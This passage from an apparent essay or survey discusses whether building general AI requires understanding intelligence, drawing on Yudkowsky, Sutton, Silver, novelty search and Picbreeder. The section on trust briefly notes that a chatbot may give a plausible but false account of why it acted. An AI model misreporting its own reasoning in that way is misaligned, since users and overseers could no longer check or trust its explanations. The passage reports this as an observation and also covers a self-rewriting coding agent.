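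A programmer can often test answers without being able to list them, so the dark-matter argument moves too quickly from one to the other. Someone who doesn't know which two numbers multiply to give 8,051 can still confirm that 83 and 97 do. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter suggested a program that generates random hypotheses about dark matter and checks them against existing data. Another replied that this would take far too long unless the program had some way to tell which guesses were promising. Deutsch could make the deeper objection that an explanation can fit the data and still be a bad one. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that there is no fixed criterion of truth for explanations. If he is right, nobody can write a complete test for them.

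But a search can work with an incomplete test. As one commenter pointed out, the test needs only to give some information about which candidates are better. It could even reward something else that creativity helps with. For example, Deutsch thinks the human brain evolved because it helped people preserve cultural knowledge, not because it helped them invent things. He argues that people needed creativity even to copy complicated behavior, because they had to guess what it was for. If he is right, creativity arose through selection for preserving knowledge, though this took a very long time.

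### Yudkowsky in 2008 and 2025

Yudkowsky attacked the hope of building intelligence without understanding it in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008). He listed five plans that he had heard people propose:

- Buy a supercomputer that performs as many operations per second as the brain, and run the most advanced neural network algorithms on it.
- Wait until the Internet is large and complex enough for intelligence to emerge from it.
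- Program a computer with a huge number of common-sense facts and let it reason about them.
- Scan the human brain in detail and duplicate its parts.
- Use an enormous amount of computing power to repeat natural selection.

Yudkowsky thought that all five approaches let people believe they could build AI without knowing exactly how intelligence works, though he accepted that this might be true. He wrote that copying the brain and repeating evolution would both work eventually, but he did not say this of the other three. He added that repeating evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon.

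His main complaint was that people who don't understand intelligence tend to treat their ignorance as a fact about intelligence itself, conclude that nobody could understand it, and then look for something big enough to solve the problem by force. He compared them to alchemists, who memorized what they could do with acids without learning why it happened. Once scientists understood chemistry, it became much easier, and they had a better idea of what was possible. In an essay collected on Read the Sequences, he complained that academics could get credit for a seemingly complete model by labeling its gaps "emergent phenomena", when they would have done better to admit that they didn't know how those parts worked.

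The 2008 essay therefore argues that understanding makes the work easier and keeps researchers from promising too much, but not that it is strictly necessary. The summary in *Seq Rerun: Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a LessWrong post that reintroduced the essay, made the stronger claim that anyone who wants to make actual progress must truly understand what they are trying to make.

The economist Robin Hanson replied to the original essay that some systems may be a mass of details with no central insight. He added that anyone hoping for powerful insights should ask how often they occur and how many the project would need, and he found the record so far discouraging. Yudkowsky answered that whether such insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone is likely to find them soon. Hanson's point still counts against telling developers to wait, because an explanation of intelligence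 may exist but take a century to find, and a project that waited for it would produce nothing in the meantime.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. On a page of the book's website, *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, they state that nobody needs a precise definition of intelligence to build it. People made fire long before they understood the chemistry of combustion, and Yudkowsky and Soares think people are now well on their way to making intelligent machines without understanding intelligence. On another page, *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, they write that recent AI systems are "grown", and that developers made progress by finding ways to do this while attempts to understand intelligence ran into years of dead ends.

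Yudkowsky's assessment of what people can build without understanding had clearly shifted by 2025. His 2025 statement doesn't strictly contradict the 2008 essay, since the statement is about definitions and in the essay he asked for an explanation of mechanisms, but the comparison with fire covers mechanisms too. Running neural networks on very large computers resembles the first plan on his list, which he had not counted among those that would eventually work.

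Yudkowsky still thinks that understanding intelligence is valuable. He and Soares still compare AI to alchemy, and they still think that scientists could in principle understand intelligence, partly because it shows regularities. Much the same genes gave people the brains to chip handaxes and to design nuclear reactors, which would be surprising if every task needed its own mechanism. In 2008 Yudkowsky warned that someone who built an AI without understanding it could not predict a good outcome, and by 2025 this danger had become the center of his argument.

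Yudkowsky and Soares apply the word "intelligence" to what a machine can do, whatever process produces it, so a system that does excellent science counts as a success in building intelligence even if its designers cannot explain it. Guan would not accept this, because he thinks a machine can perform well without being intelligent. The designers would still have to show him that the right kind of process produced the results.

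### Writing a program and finding one

The main reply to all three writers is that a learning algorithm can find a program that its designers could neither write nor explain. A programmer who writes a program by hand has to know each step. Shannon could give his chess program a value for the queen only because chess players had already worked one out. A developer can search for a program without knowing what the best one looks like, but needs a set of candidate programs, a way to score them, and a rule for moving from one candidate to the next.

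A very small example shows the difference. Suppose that a program multiplies its input by an adjustable weight w, and that for an input of 2 the correct output is 6. The developer starts with w = 1 and uses this rule to change it:

new w = w + 0.2 × (6 − 2w)

The part in parentheses is the error, the correct output minus the program's output. At first the program outputs 2, so the error is 4 and w rises to 1.8. The next error is 2.4, which raises w to 2.28, and further steps bring it closer to 3. The developer never wrote "multiply by 3". Anyone can see what a program with one weight does by looking at that weight. A large neural network has billions of weights, and reading them one by one explains almost nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with Deep Blue, whose hand-written code people can inspect piece by piece. They add that knowing a language model's overall design hardly begins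 to explain what its individual weights do.

Search therefore shows that developers need not understand the mechanisms in the machine they end up with. Defenders can answer that understanding is needed earlier, because somebody had to choose the kind of network, the score and the training data, and most possible choices would have produced nothing useful. A speaker interviewed for Web of Stories said that a person had adjusted how many layers a Go-playing program's network had, how many examples it received, and how much control one part had over another.

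Whether this rescues the view depends on what the people making those choices knew. The speaker declined to call their work engineering and described it as a mixture of human manipulation and learning. If they tried different numbers of layers and kept the one that won the most games, they were testing performance and needed no theory of intelligence. The speaker also proposed letting the computer make these adjustments through a process like evolution, which would leave people even less to decide. Defenders could insist that every such choice expresses some view of intelligence, but their claim would then be as trivial as Wang's claim about implicit definitions.

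*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts the view that evolution equipped the brain with many specialized modules with the view that the brain is mostly a general learning system that acquires its abilities from experience. If the brain is a collection of modules, AGI developers may have a long list of mechanisms to understand. If it is mainly a learning system, a good theory of learning might be most of the theory of intelligence they need, and researchers who study why some learning algorithms generalize better than others are already working on one. Understanding would still have a role, but a much smaller one than Guan or Deutsch has in mind, because researchers would understand how a machine learns without being able to explain how it does the things it has learned.

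### Understanding as a condition of trust

Even if developers can build intelligence without understanding it, other people may have good reason not to rely on the result. Guan gives two relevant arguments, one about whether a machine is useful to people and one about whether it can explain itself.

The argument about usefulness starts with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the story to show that a machine can achieve the goal someone gave it and still harm them. Russell's remedy is for machines to learn what people actually prefer. Guan thinks this is harder than it sounds, because preferences depend on reasons. Suppose someone asks a machine for coffee and there is none nearby. If she is thirsty, a glass of water will do. If she is tired and has an important meeting in half an hour, she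 needs an energy drink. A machine that cannot connect her request to her reason for it will struggle to choose, so Guan concludes that a machine has to be intelligent to be reliably useful.

Guan draws on John Tasioulas's work on the rule of law for the argument about explanation. People can accept a legal decision without giving up their own judgment if they can see that it follows from general laws published in advance. They can't check this when a machine makes the decision and cannot explain it. Guan adds that the explanation must be true. A chatbot asked why it did something might satisfy the user by giving the answer a person would probably give, even if that answer has nothing to do with what happened inside it.

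Both arguments are about what a finished machine should be able to do, and they don't show that its developers need a theory of intelligence to build it. Developers could train a machine to ask why the user wants coffee as a goal in its own right. Intelligence wouldn't be enough anyway, since a skilled con artist understands what his victims want and can explain himself persuasively. The point about true explanations is stronger, because checking a machine's account of its decision means comparing it with what the machine actually did, which takes some understanding of how that machine works.

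Yudkowsky's worry about prediction leads to a similar requirement. Tests show how a system behaves in the conditions tested. To expect the same behavior in new conditions, people need a reason to think that whatever produced it will keep working. Inspecting the mechanism can provide a reason but not a guarantee, since Deep Blue sometimes played strangely even though Hsu's team had written it themselves. People trust doctors without knowing how doctors' brains work because they have long experience of other people and the ways they go wrong. They have much less experience of machines whose abilities came from a search.

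Trusting an AI system requires understanding that particular system, but researchers could gain that understanding after building it. They could study a trained network as biologists study an animal that nobody designed, and keep it out of important work until they could explain what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that something like ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, might remain hard to understand even after decades of study, because the machinery behind a single behavior could be spread over a thousand places in the network. Studying a system after building it is also safe only while the system is too weak to do serious harm before the researchers finish.

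## The case that intelligence can arise from pursuing performance

Human intelligence arose without anyone understanding it first. Animals that left more surviving offspring passed on more of their genes, and over hundreds of millions of years this produced brains that can do physics. Natural selection involves no definition of intelligence or theory of how minds work, and it favors intelligence only where intelligence helps an animal reproduce. People who hold the emergence thesis take this as proof that pursuing a goal other than intelligence can produce general intelligence.

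### Evolution as a precedent

Evolution produced intelligence without an account of it, so such an account is not always necessary. This is weaker evidence that developers can do the same, because evolution took billions of years and a whole planet, where living things had to cope with predators, disease, bad weather and one another.

Humanlike intelligence is also an unusual outcome of evolution. Beetles and bacteria have been under selection for reproduction for just as long, and they haven't developed it. If such selection produces it in only one lineage out of millions, a developer who sets up a similar process could wait a very long time for the same result.

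Developers have an advantage over evolution because a learning algorithm uses each error to guide the next change, whereas mutations are random. Nobody knows how much of evolution's search this would let them skip.

Silver and colleagues suggest that human intelligence comes from two processes. Selection for reproductive success may explain the brain a baby is born with, and the child's own trial and error, guided by internal rewards, may explain how that brain becomes an adult's. A developer who starts with a network of random weights needs a substitute for both processes.

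### Hillis on what a builder needs to know

Hillis (1988), in *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior*, imagined thought emerging from a large enough network of artificial neurons, just as simple rules about how water molecules interact produce the symmetry of snowflakes, whose shapes nobody would guess from the rules. Hillis, who designed computers with tens of thousands of processors, called emergence a "seductive idea" because it would let people build intelligence without first understanding it. But he thought the concept gave a builder no practical help, because it explains neither how to construct such a system nor why it would work. He therefore asked what the builder would need to know at a minimum.

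Hillis estimated that an intelligent machine would need to store about a billion bits, give or take a factor of 100, which the computers of 1988 could hold. Experiments on memorizing random syllables suggested that people store well under 100 bits a second. Even at 100 bits a second, someone who learned for 16 hours a day and never forgot anything would have stored only about 42 billion bits by the age of twenty. Hillis also guessed that the machine would have to read about 100 billion bits of memory a second, which a computer with 65,536 processors could already do. No such computer became intelligent, so either his estimates were much too low or builders lacked something other than size and speed.

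Hillis thought the key question was how much people building AI had to understand. In his first example, physicists had reproduced whirlpools and turbulence using imaginary particles that all had the same mass and speed, moved along a hexagonal grid and bounced off one another like billiard balls. Real molecules interact quite differently, but in the model, as in reality, collisions conserve energy and particles don't disappear. Hillis pointed out that the physicists knew a lot about fluids, which helped them decide which features to keep.

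In his second example, Hillis knew much less about what he was building. He simulated evolution in a population of programs for sorting numbers, where the faster and more accurate programs were more likely to survive and produce offspring. After tens of thousands of generations, the simulation produced very efficient sorting programs. Hillis didn't understand in detail how they worked, and he admitted that he would have had very little idea how to fix the simulation if it had failed.

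The sorting programs are good evidence that a builder can succeed with little understanding, but sorting is easy to test. A simulation can automatically check whether millions of lists of numbers are in order. Hillis had no such test for intelligence. He also guessed that the emergent system would only be able to support thought, and that people would then have to teach it human knowledge much as they teach a child.

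### Research without a shared definition

Stanford's AI100 study panel wrote in *Defining AI*, part of its 2016 report, that the lack of a precise, universally accepted definition of AI has probably helped the field to grow and to advance ever faster. The panel described researchers as following a rough sense of direction and an imperative to "get on with it".

The panel immediately added that a definition "remains important", and it adopted one from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson. He defined intelligence as the quality that lets something function appropriately and with foresight in its environment. The panel's remark was also about a definition that everybody accepts. A field can lack such a definition even if every project in it has its own carefully chosen one, so the remark doesn't show that individual projects do better without a definition.

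Peter Stone, the first author listed on the panel's report, later went further in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI* (Stone, 2020), a reply to Wang. He agreed that a working definition can help researchers focus, but denied that research is "misguided" if it isn't closely tied to one. He thought the field benefits from some projects with no direct tie to any definition, and warned that definitions can exclude work that deserves a place.

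Neural networks show why that warning matters. If researchers in 1960 had agreed that intelligence consists of logic and search, they could have decided that neural networks were not AI. But Stone's argument is about the whole field, which can make progress even if many projects fail, as long as a few succeed. Someone choosing a single project still needs a reason to expect that one to work.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

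In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, looked back over seventy years of AI research. He concluded that, in the long run, general methods that make use of more computation far outperform methods that rely on researchers' knowledge of a subject or their ideas about how they themselves think.

Sutton's explanation starts with the falling price of computation. If the price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten years. He says most researchers work as though they will always have the computer they have now. Within a single project, that assumption is nearly true, and adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve the results. He accepts that this always helps at first, but later the gains level off, and the added knowledge has made the program too complicated to take full advantage of faster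 machines.

Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. In the 1970s, the American defense research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some teams built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used statistical methods that needed much more computation, and those teams won. Decades later, deep learning recognized speech far better, using even less human knowledge and even more computation. In vision, researchers once wrote programs that looked for edges or simple solid shapes. Neural networks have since replaced these programs and perform much better.

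Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that developers should stop trying to write them down. He argues that they should build in only the methods that can discover such contents. Search and learning are the two methods that seem to him to improve without limit as computation grows.

This seriously challenges Guan's advice that developers identify the features of intelligence and add them one by one. In Sutton's cases, researchers had ideas about how people hear and see, and machines did better once developers dropped most of them. He doesn't claim that developers can drop everything. Vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image. Developers built that in because a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the picture.

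The essay doesn't challenge Chollet in the same way. Researchers in all four of Sutton's cases set out to win a game, transcribe speech or name the object in a picture. These goals were narrow and clear from the start, and his history is about which methods reach such goals. He also chose the cases himself and didn't compare them with projects that used a lot of computation and failed.

### One reward, many abilities

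In 2021, Sutton, David Silver and two colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, argued that developers might need only a narrow goal. Their paper, *Reward is enough*, proposes that pursuing one simple reward can produce many abilities if the environment is complicated enough.

The main example in "Reward Is Enough" is a squirrel whose only reward is to avoid hunger. It needs perception to tell good nuts from bad ones and motor control to collect them. It has to plan where to store nuts and remember where it put them. It also needs some social intelligence, because other squirrels steal and it can protect its store by bluffing about the location. Nobody has to set memory or planning as a separate goal, because the squirrel needs both to avoid hunger.

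Suppose a squirrel finds 300 nuts in autumn, eats 100 and buries 200. With a poor memory it recovers one buried nut in five, so it eats 140 in total. With a good memory it recovers four in five and eats 260. The reward counts only nuts eaten, but the squirrel can't get the higher total without remembering. If fresh nuts lay on the ground all winter, the squirrel could eat as much as it liked with either memory, and a good memory would bring no extra reward. The need for memory therefore comes from the environment as well as the reward.

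Silver and colleagues think the choice of reward matters surprisingly little. They imagine a machine that earns a point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, use vehicles, and eventually set up a company to quarry and shape new pebbles. They note that a designer could always produce an ability by rewarding it directly, for example by giving a machine a point for each grammatical sentence. They make the more ambitious claim that pursuing a reward can also produce abilities that nobody rewarded directly.

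They also answer Chollet's point about shortcuts. A developer can store the right move for every position in tic-tac-toe, but an early human might have been born in Africa or the Arctic, and might have faced lions or polar bears, drought, war or blindness. No animal's brain could hold the knowledge needed for all its possible lives, so the individual has to learn what its own life requires and apply it to new situations. In an environment like that, shortcuts are not enough, and general ability becomes the most efficient way to get the reward.

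The argument is strongest here, but it is about the behavior that would earn the most reward, which a real learner may never find. Burying a nut takes effort today and brings no food for months, so a squirrel that learned only from its own rewards might give up on burying long before winter. Silver and colleagues hypothesize that intelligence can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. They separately conjecture that powerful agents learning by trial and error in complex environments will in practice become intelligent, but they offer no guarantee of how much experience this would take.

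TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the claim so vague that it was almost meaningless and complained that the paper repeats it without specific evidence. That is a little unfair, since Silver and colleagues do cite game-playing programs and robots that developed abilities nobody had rewarded separately, though they concede that these examples are far narrower than anything an animal faces. But the conjecture is hard to refute, because if an agent fails to become intelligent, defenders of the conjecture can always say that the agent was not powerful enough or the environment not rich enough.

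### The era of experience

By 2025, learning mostly from human writing had given language models a far wider range of abilities than any game-playing program had. Silver and Sutton (2025) acknowledged this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, writing that reinforcement learning had mastered many simulated tasks with a single, precise reward but had not carried over to open-ended problems in the real world.

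Silver and Sutton argued that imitating people also limited what machines could achieve. A machine that imitates people can become competent at what people already do, but it can't find something that people have missed. Human judges don't solve the problem if they score an answer before anyone has tried it, because a machine trained on their scores can't discover a strategy that they underrate. Silver and Sutton proposed basing rewards on results instead. An assistant that recommends cake recipes could learn from whether people enjoyed the cake, and a machine that designs materials could learn from measurements of their strength.

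Their best evidence was AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about a hundred thousand proofs written by people, then generated about a hundred million more with a system that checks each step. In 2024, AlphaProof and a second DeepMind program, AlphaGeometry 2, together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students. However, a proof checker gives a definite answer with little computation, and most real-world problems have no comparable test. For example, it may take years to learn whether a medical treatment worked.

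In the 2025 paper, Silver and Sutton still mention the argument that a single reward signal could be enough for broad intelligence, but they accept that a machine pursuing one fixed signal doesn't seem like something people could direct to whatever task they choose. A machine that only collected pebbles might be intelligent, but few people would want one. They suggest a reward that changes with the user. For someone who wants to get fit, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the combination would gradually be corrected based on the user's satisfaction.

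Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue the idea at his startup, Ineffable Intelligence. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes his plan for an "endlessly learning superintelligence" that discovers the foundations of all knowledge on its own. Sequoia, one of the company's investors, says in its announcement, *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, that the system will learn without imitation or the initial training on existing data that language models receive. In September 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) put the company's value at $5 billion. The valuation shows that investors find the idea plausible, but it isn't evidence that the idea works.

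Silver presents his project as a way to explain intelligence as well as build it. In Welingelichte Kringen's *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker*, a Dutch news report, he compares his aim with Darwin's achievement. He says Darwin's law explained all life, and his company's law will explain and build all intelligence. Darwin could explain how eyes evolve without knowing how each part of an eye works. Silver seems to want a similar law that explains how intelligence arises and leaves the details of any particular mind to the learning process.

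### Whether one number can be enough

The best-developed objection to *Reward is enough* is that intelligent beings pursue several aims at once. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, point out that the reward in *Reward is enough* is always a scalar, meaning a single number. Silver and colleagues say that a single number can combine several aims if each is given a weight. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weights can't produce every reasonable compromise between them.

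Suppose that a kitchen robot can make three meals, each with a score out of 10 for health and another for enjoyment. Plain cabbage gets 10 and 0, cake gets 0 and 10, and stew gets 4 and 4. The robot's reward is

reward = w × health + (1 − w) × enjoyment

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. The stew earns 4 whatever the weight. With w at 0.5, cabbage and cake both earn 5, and any other weight raises one of them above 5. The robot will therefore never make stew, although many people would choose it.

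A developer can fix this example and keep the reward a single number by making it equal to the lower of the two scores. The stew then earns 4 and the other meals earn nothing. Other preferences are harder to convert. Someone might always choose the safer option and consider enjoyment only when two options are equally safe. Vamplew and colleagues note that no single number can represent an ordering like this in general.

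They also argue that separate rewards make it easier to adapt. If the robot receives only the combined number, it can't tell how much of it came from health, so it has little information to use when its owner starts to care more about health. If it receives both scores, it can learn about both from the start and change its cooking almost at once.

Animals appear to have separate rewards too. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days, and Vamplew and colleagues think bodies have distinct systems for them because no single signal could do both jobs. But they also describe evolution as optimizing only for reproductive success, which would mean that a process with one objective produced animals with many objectives. This somewhat supports the idea that one measure of success can be enough, although a developer might have to repeat much of evolution's search to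 benefit from it.

Even if Vamplew and colleagues are right, they have not shown that developers need an account of intelligence. They accept that a single reward is enough for knowledge, learning, imitation and the basic use of language, and they propose several rewards for the rest. A developer could supply several rewards without defining intelligence. They also think that a single reward, even if it did lead to general intelligence, would carry an unacceptable risk of unsafe or unethical behavior. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, goes further and denies that maximizing reward can explain even learning or imitation.

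### Choosing the environment

An agent that maximizes its reward in tic-tac-toe will learn only tic-tac-toe. Developers who want general intelligence therefore have to put the agent in an environment where earning reward requires it, and choosing that environment may require some idea of what general intelligence involves. Sequoia's announcement describes Ineffable's agent as learning "in a world built to teach it", and whoever builds that world has to decide what it should teach.

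Silver and colleagues reply that the details of the environment don't matter much. They point out that children develop sophisticated abilities across very different cultures and kinds of schooling, and they expect a good learning agent to develop some form of intelligence in any rich environment. The comparison with children supports this less than they suggest, because every child inherits a brain that evolution had already shaped. Children also all grow up among other people in the real world, so their surroundings differ much less from one another than the real world differs from a simulation.

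Developers could avoid deciding which abilities the environment should demand by letting the agent learn in the real world, as Silver and Sutton partly propose. But learning there is slow, and mistakes can be expensive or dangerous. Silver and Sutton mention that trials of a new drug can't be completed overnight, and they think such delays might slow AI's self-improvement. Developers who use simulations to save time must again decide what to include in them.

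Choosing an environment still takes much less knowledge than designing a mind. A developer might require only that the environment be varied, keep changing, and contain other agents. The fluid model in Hillis's example kept only two facts about real molecules, though the physicists' wider knowledge of fluids helped them choose those two. Whether a short list of requirements counts as an account of intelligence depends on how someone uses it. A developer who chooses between two simulations by asking which demands the wider range of abilities is using a rough measure of general ability that resembles Legg and Hutter's.

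### Sutton's own definition

Sutton has a definition of intelligence. His 2016 essay starts from McCarthy's, and *Reward is enough* quotes the same one before restating the problem as maximizing reward. In *The Bitter Lesson*, he rejects theories of how minds work inside, but he has never argued that developers should do without a general idea of what a mind is for, and his own research depends on one.

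Silver and his colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and this definition affects which methods they take seriously. They argue that a system could not become intelligent just by finding patterns in what it observes or predicting what it will observe next, because these alone give it no way to choose an action. They also reject imitation, because a machine that learned only from human examples could not pursue goals that people don't have, in places where people don't live. Someone who defined intelligence as understanding the world might have put prediction first.

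## The case that fixed objectives hold research back

Chollet wants developers to aim at a measure of general ability, while Silver and Sutton want machines to pursue reward. But Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who study evolutionary algorithms, argued in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) that a search for an ambitious goal can fail because each step is meant to get closer to that goal.

Lehman and Stanley's argument concerns stepping stones, the intermediate results a search has to pass through to reach its goal. A program with an objective keeps the candidates closest to it and discards the rest, which works only if each stepping stone is closer to the goal than the one before. Their counterexample is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. To escape, the person first has to push their fingers together, which seems to make things worse.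 Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if following the objective is unlikely to lead to the solution in a reasonable time, and they expect ambitious goals to be more deceptive than modest ones. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* likewise argues that the more ambitious the objective, the less useful its score is for deciding which way to go.

The early neglect of neural networks fits this argument, since a small network did not look much like human reasoning. A stepping stone toward intelligence might not look like an aspect of intelligence, which is a problem for Guan's advice to add one crucial aspect after another.

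### Searching for novelty

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones and ignores how close it comes to the goal. They tested it on simulated robots in mazes. Each robot has a neural network that controls it, six sensors that measure the distance to the nearest obstacle, and four that show roughly which way the goal lies. The search works as follows:

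1. The program creates a population of 250 small neural networks.
2. It lets each network steer a robot for a fixed time and records the robot's behavior, which in the maze means only the place where it ends up.
3. It gives each robot a novelty score by comparing its behavior with the behavior of the current population and of an archive of earlier robots.
4. It adds a robot to the archive if the score is above a set threshold.
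5. It makes altered copies of the highest-scoring networks, sometimes adding a neuron or a connection, and returns to step 2.

The program checks whether a robot has reached the goal only so that it knows when to stop. The novelty score is the average distance to the nearest earlier behaviors:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ), for i from 1 to k

Here x is the new behavior, μ₁ to μₖ are the k behaviors most similar to it, and dist measures how much two behaviors differ. In the maze, dist is the squared distance between two final positions. Suppose k is 3. A robot that stops 1, 2 and 2 units from its three nearest neighbors scores (1 + 4 + 4) ÷ 3 = 3. A robot that stops 10, 10 and 20 units away scores (100 + 100 + 400) ÷ 3 = 200, so the program is more likely to copy the second robot, even if it stopped farther from the goal. Once many robots have stopped in the same dead end, another robot that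 stops there scores almost zero.

Lehman and Stanley give two reasons why this doesn't amount to trying every possible network, which would take far too long. Huge numbers of different networks steer the robot to the same place, so there are far fewer behaviors than networks. The networks also start small and grow, so simple behaviors tend to appear before complicated ones.

For comparison, Lehman and Stanley ran the same program with a score that rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal, and again with random scores. They used a medium maze and a hard one, and later removed two outer walls from the hard one. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that could reach the goal.

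| Maze | Rewarding closeness | Rewarding novelty | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tested |

In the hard maze, dead ends lead toward the goal, and a robot has to move away from the goal before it can get there. Rewarding robots for being close to the goal worked no better than scoring them at random. Even in the medium maze, rewarding closeness took about three times as many attempts as novelty search.

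Lehman and Stanley designed the hard maze to be deceptive, so their result shows that an objective can ruin a search, but not how often this happens. A score based on the length of the remaining route, rather than the straight-line distance, would have guided the robots well. But a programmer can only write that score after working out the route, and for a goal like intelligence, nobody knows the route in advance.

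They also tried a standard problem, making a simulated two-legged robot walk. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced walkers that covered an average of 4.04 meters in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 meters for a search that rewarded distance. The best walker from novelty search covered 13.7 meters, and the best from the distance search covered 6.8. A robot that starts to swing its legs back and forth often falls over at first, so a search that rewards distance tends to discard it, while novelty search rewards it if it falls in a new way.

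Lehman and Stanley warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is "better" than pursuing an objective. Novelty search does not select for improvements to a solution once it has found one, so they suggest using novelty to find a rough solution and an objective to refine it.

### Images nobody was looking for

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. A user looked at 15 images, picked one or more they liked, and received a new set of random variations on them. Users could also continue evolving images that other people had published, as Secretan, Beato and colleagues explain in *Picbreeder*. A small neural network generated each picture by calculating every pixel's brightness from its position. The site had no overall goal, but its users found recognizable butterflies, cars and apples, and a well-known skull whose ancestors looked like a crescent, a donut and a dish.

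Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, turned six of these images into targets. They used Picbreeder's algorithm but replaced the users with a score for how closely each new image matched the target. In 20 runs per target, the search matched the simplest image 14 times, a crescent 11 times and an eye once. It never matched the other three, which included a butterfly and the skull. Picbreeder's users had reached the skull in 74 generations of 15 images, or about 1,100 images. Each failed run went through 30,000 generations of 150 images, or 4.5 million images.

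This counts against the idea that a precise definition of the goal is enough to guide research, since the target specified the brightness of every pixel. Woolley and Stanley argue that a better measure of similarity would have made the search worse, because the early ancestors of these images look nothing like the final versions and would have scored even lower.

But the comparison is less fair than it looks, because Woolley and Stanley chose the skull after Picbreeder's users had found it. A shuffled deck of cards will almost certainly never come out in the same order again, but that doesn't show that wanting a particular order prevents it. Woolley and Stanley accept that the users found the skull only once, and that evolving it again from scratch would be virtually impossible even for a person. They think a search should get credit for producing many interesting things, not for finding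 the same one twice. That standard is sensible for a picture website, but it doesn't help much if a developer wants intelligence in particular.

The failure also depended on the search method. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) set the skull as a target for gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network. Gradient descent reproduced the image precisely. A fixed target can therefore work, at least when a developer already has a finished example to compare against.

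However, Kumar and colleagues found that the networks were very different inside. The Picbreeder network was well organized, with separate parts for separate features of the image. The trained network was disorganized, and changes to its weights altered the picture in incoherent ways. Kumar and colleagues compare this to "spaghetti code", in which a programmer has copied the same logic into many places instead of writing it once. They suspect that large language models have the same fault, and that it makes them worse at generalizing and at producing new ideas. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) extends the comparison to learning new skills, and reports that well-organized networks are less prone to losing old ones.

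If Kumar and colleagues are right, an objective can do harm even when a search achieves it. Similarly, Woolley and Stanley found that their successful copies of the crescent used about three times as many parts as the original. But all this evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture, and nobody knows how far it applies to a language model. Kumar and colleagues do not claim that Picbreeder's kind of search is better than ordinary training.

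### Open-ended search and language models

Researchers call a search open-ended if it keeps producing new and interesting things without settling on a final answer. Lehman, Stanley and Jeff Clune worked with Rui Wang on a 2019 open-ended program called POET, short for Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer. It generates obstacle courses while training simulated walkers to cross them. It makes new courses by altering old ones, keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard, and regularly tests walkers from one course on another. Some walkers used skills developed on other courses to cross difficult ones, where training on the difficult courses alone had failed.

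In the same year, Clune proposed applying the idea to AI as a whole. His "AI-generating algorithms" would search for the design of the network, the way it learns, and the environments it learns in. He contrasted this with the usual plan of discovering the components of intelligence one at a time and putting them together later. Guan recommends something close to that usual plan. Clune still hopes to reach general intelligence, but the search doesn't have to score every candidate by how close it comes to that goal.

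*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines a system as open-ended for an observer if the things it produces keep surprising the observer, and if studying the earlier ones makes the later ones easier to predict. Television static fails the second condition, because studying it doesn't help a viewer predict what comes next. Supporters of this work therefore still define the process, but they leave its results open.

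Language models have made open-ended search more practical. Older programs altered their candidates at random, whereas a language model can suggest a change that has some chance of working. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces several systems built on this idea, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites itself. That system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes the newer system as relying on tests instead of proofs. It keeps an archive of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write software. It picks an agent from the archive, has that agent modify its own code, and tests the new version. According to the developers' own account, Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the system can branch off from any agent in the archive,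 which helps it avoid getting stuck with a poor design.

The system improved its results from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. Much of this depended on the benchmark scores, which gave the system a clear measure of success. Keeping varied agents also mattered, because the full system significantly outperformed a version without open-ended exploration. It also outperformed a version without self-improvement. These comparisons don't show how much of the 30-point gain on SWE-bench came from the score and how much from variety, since both reduced versions kept the benchmark. The system also could not change how it maintained its archive or chose the next agent to modify, so the open-ended part was designed by people. According to The Decoder, a two-week run cost about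 $22,000.

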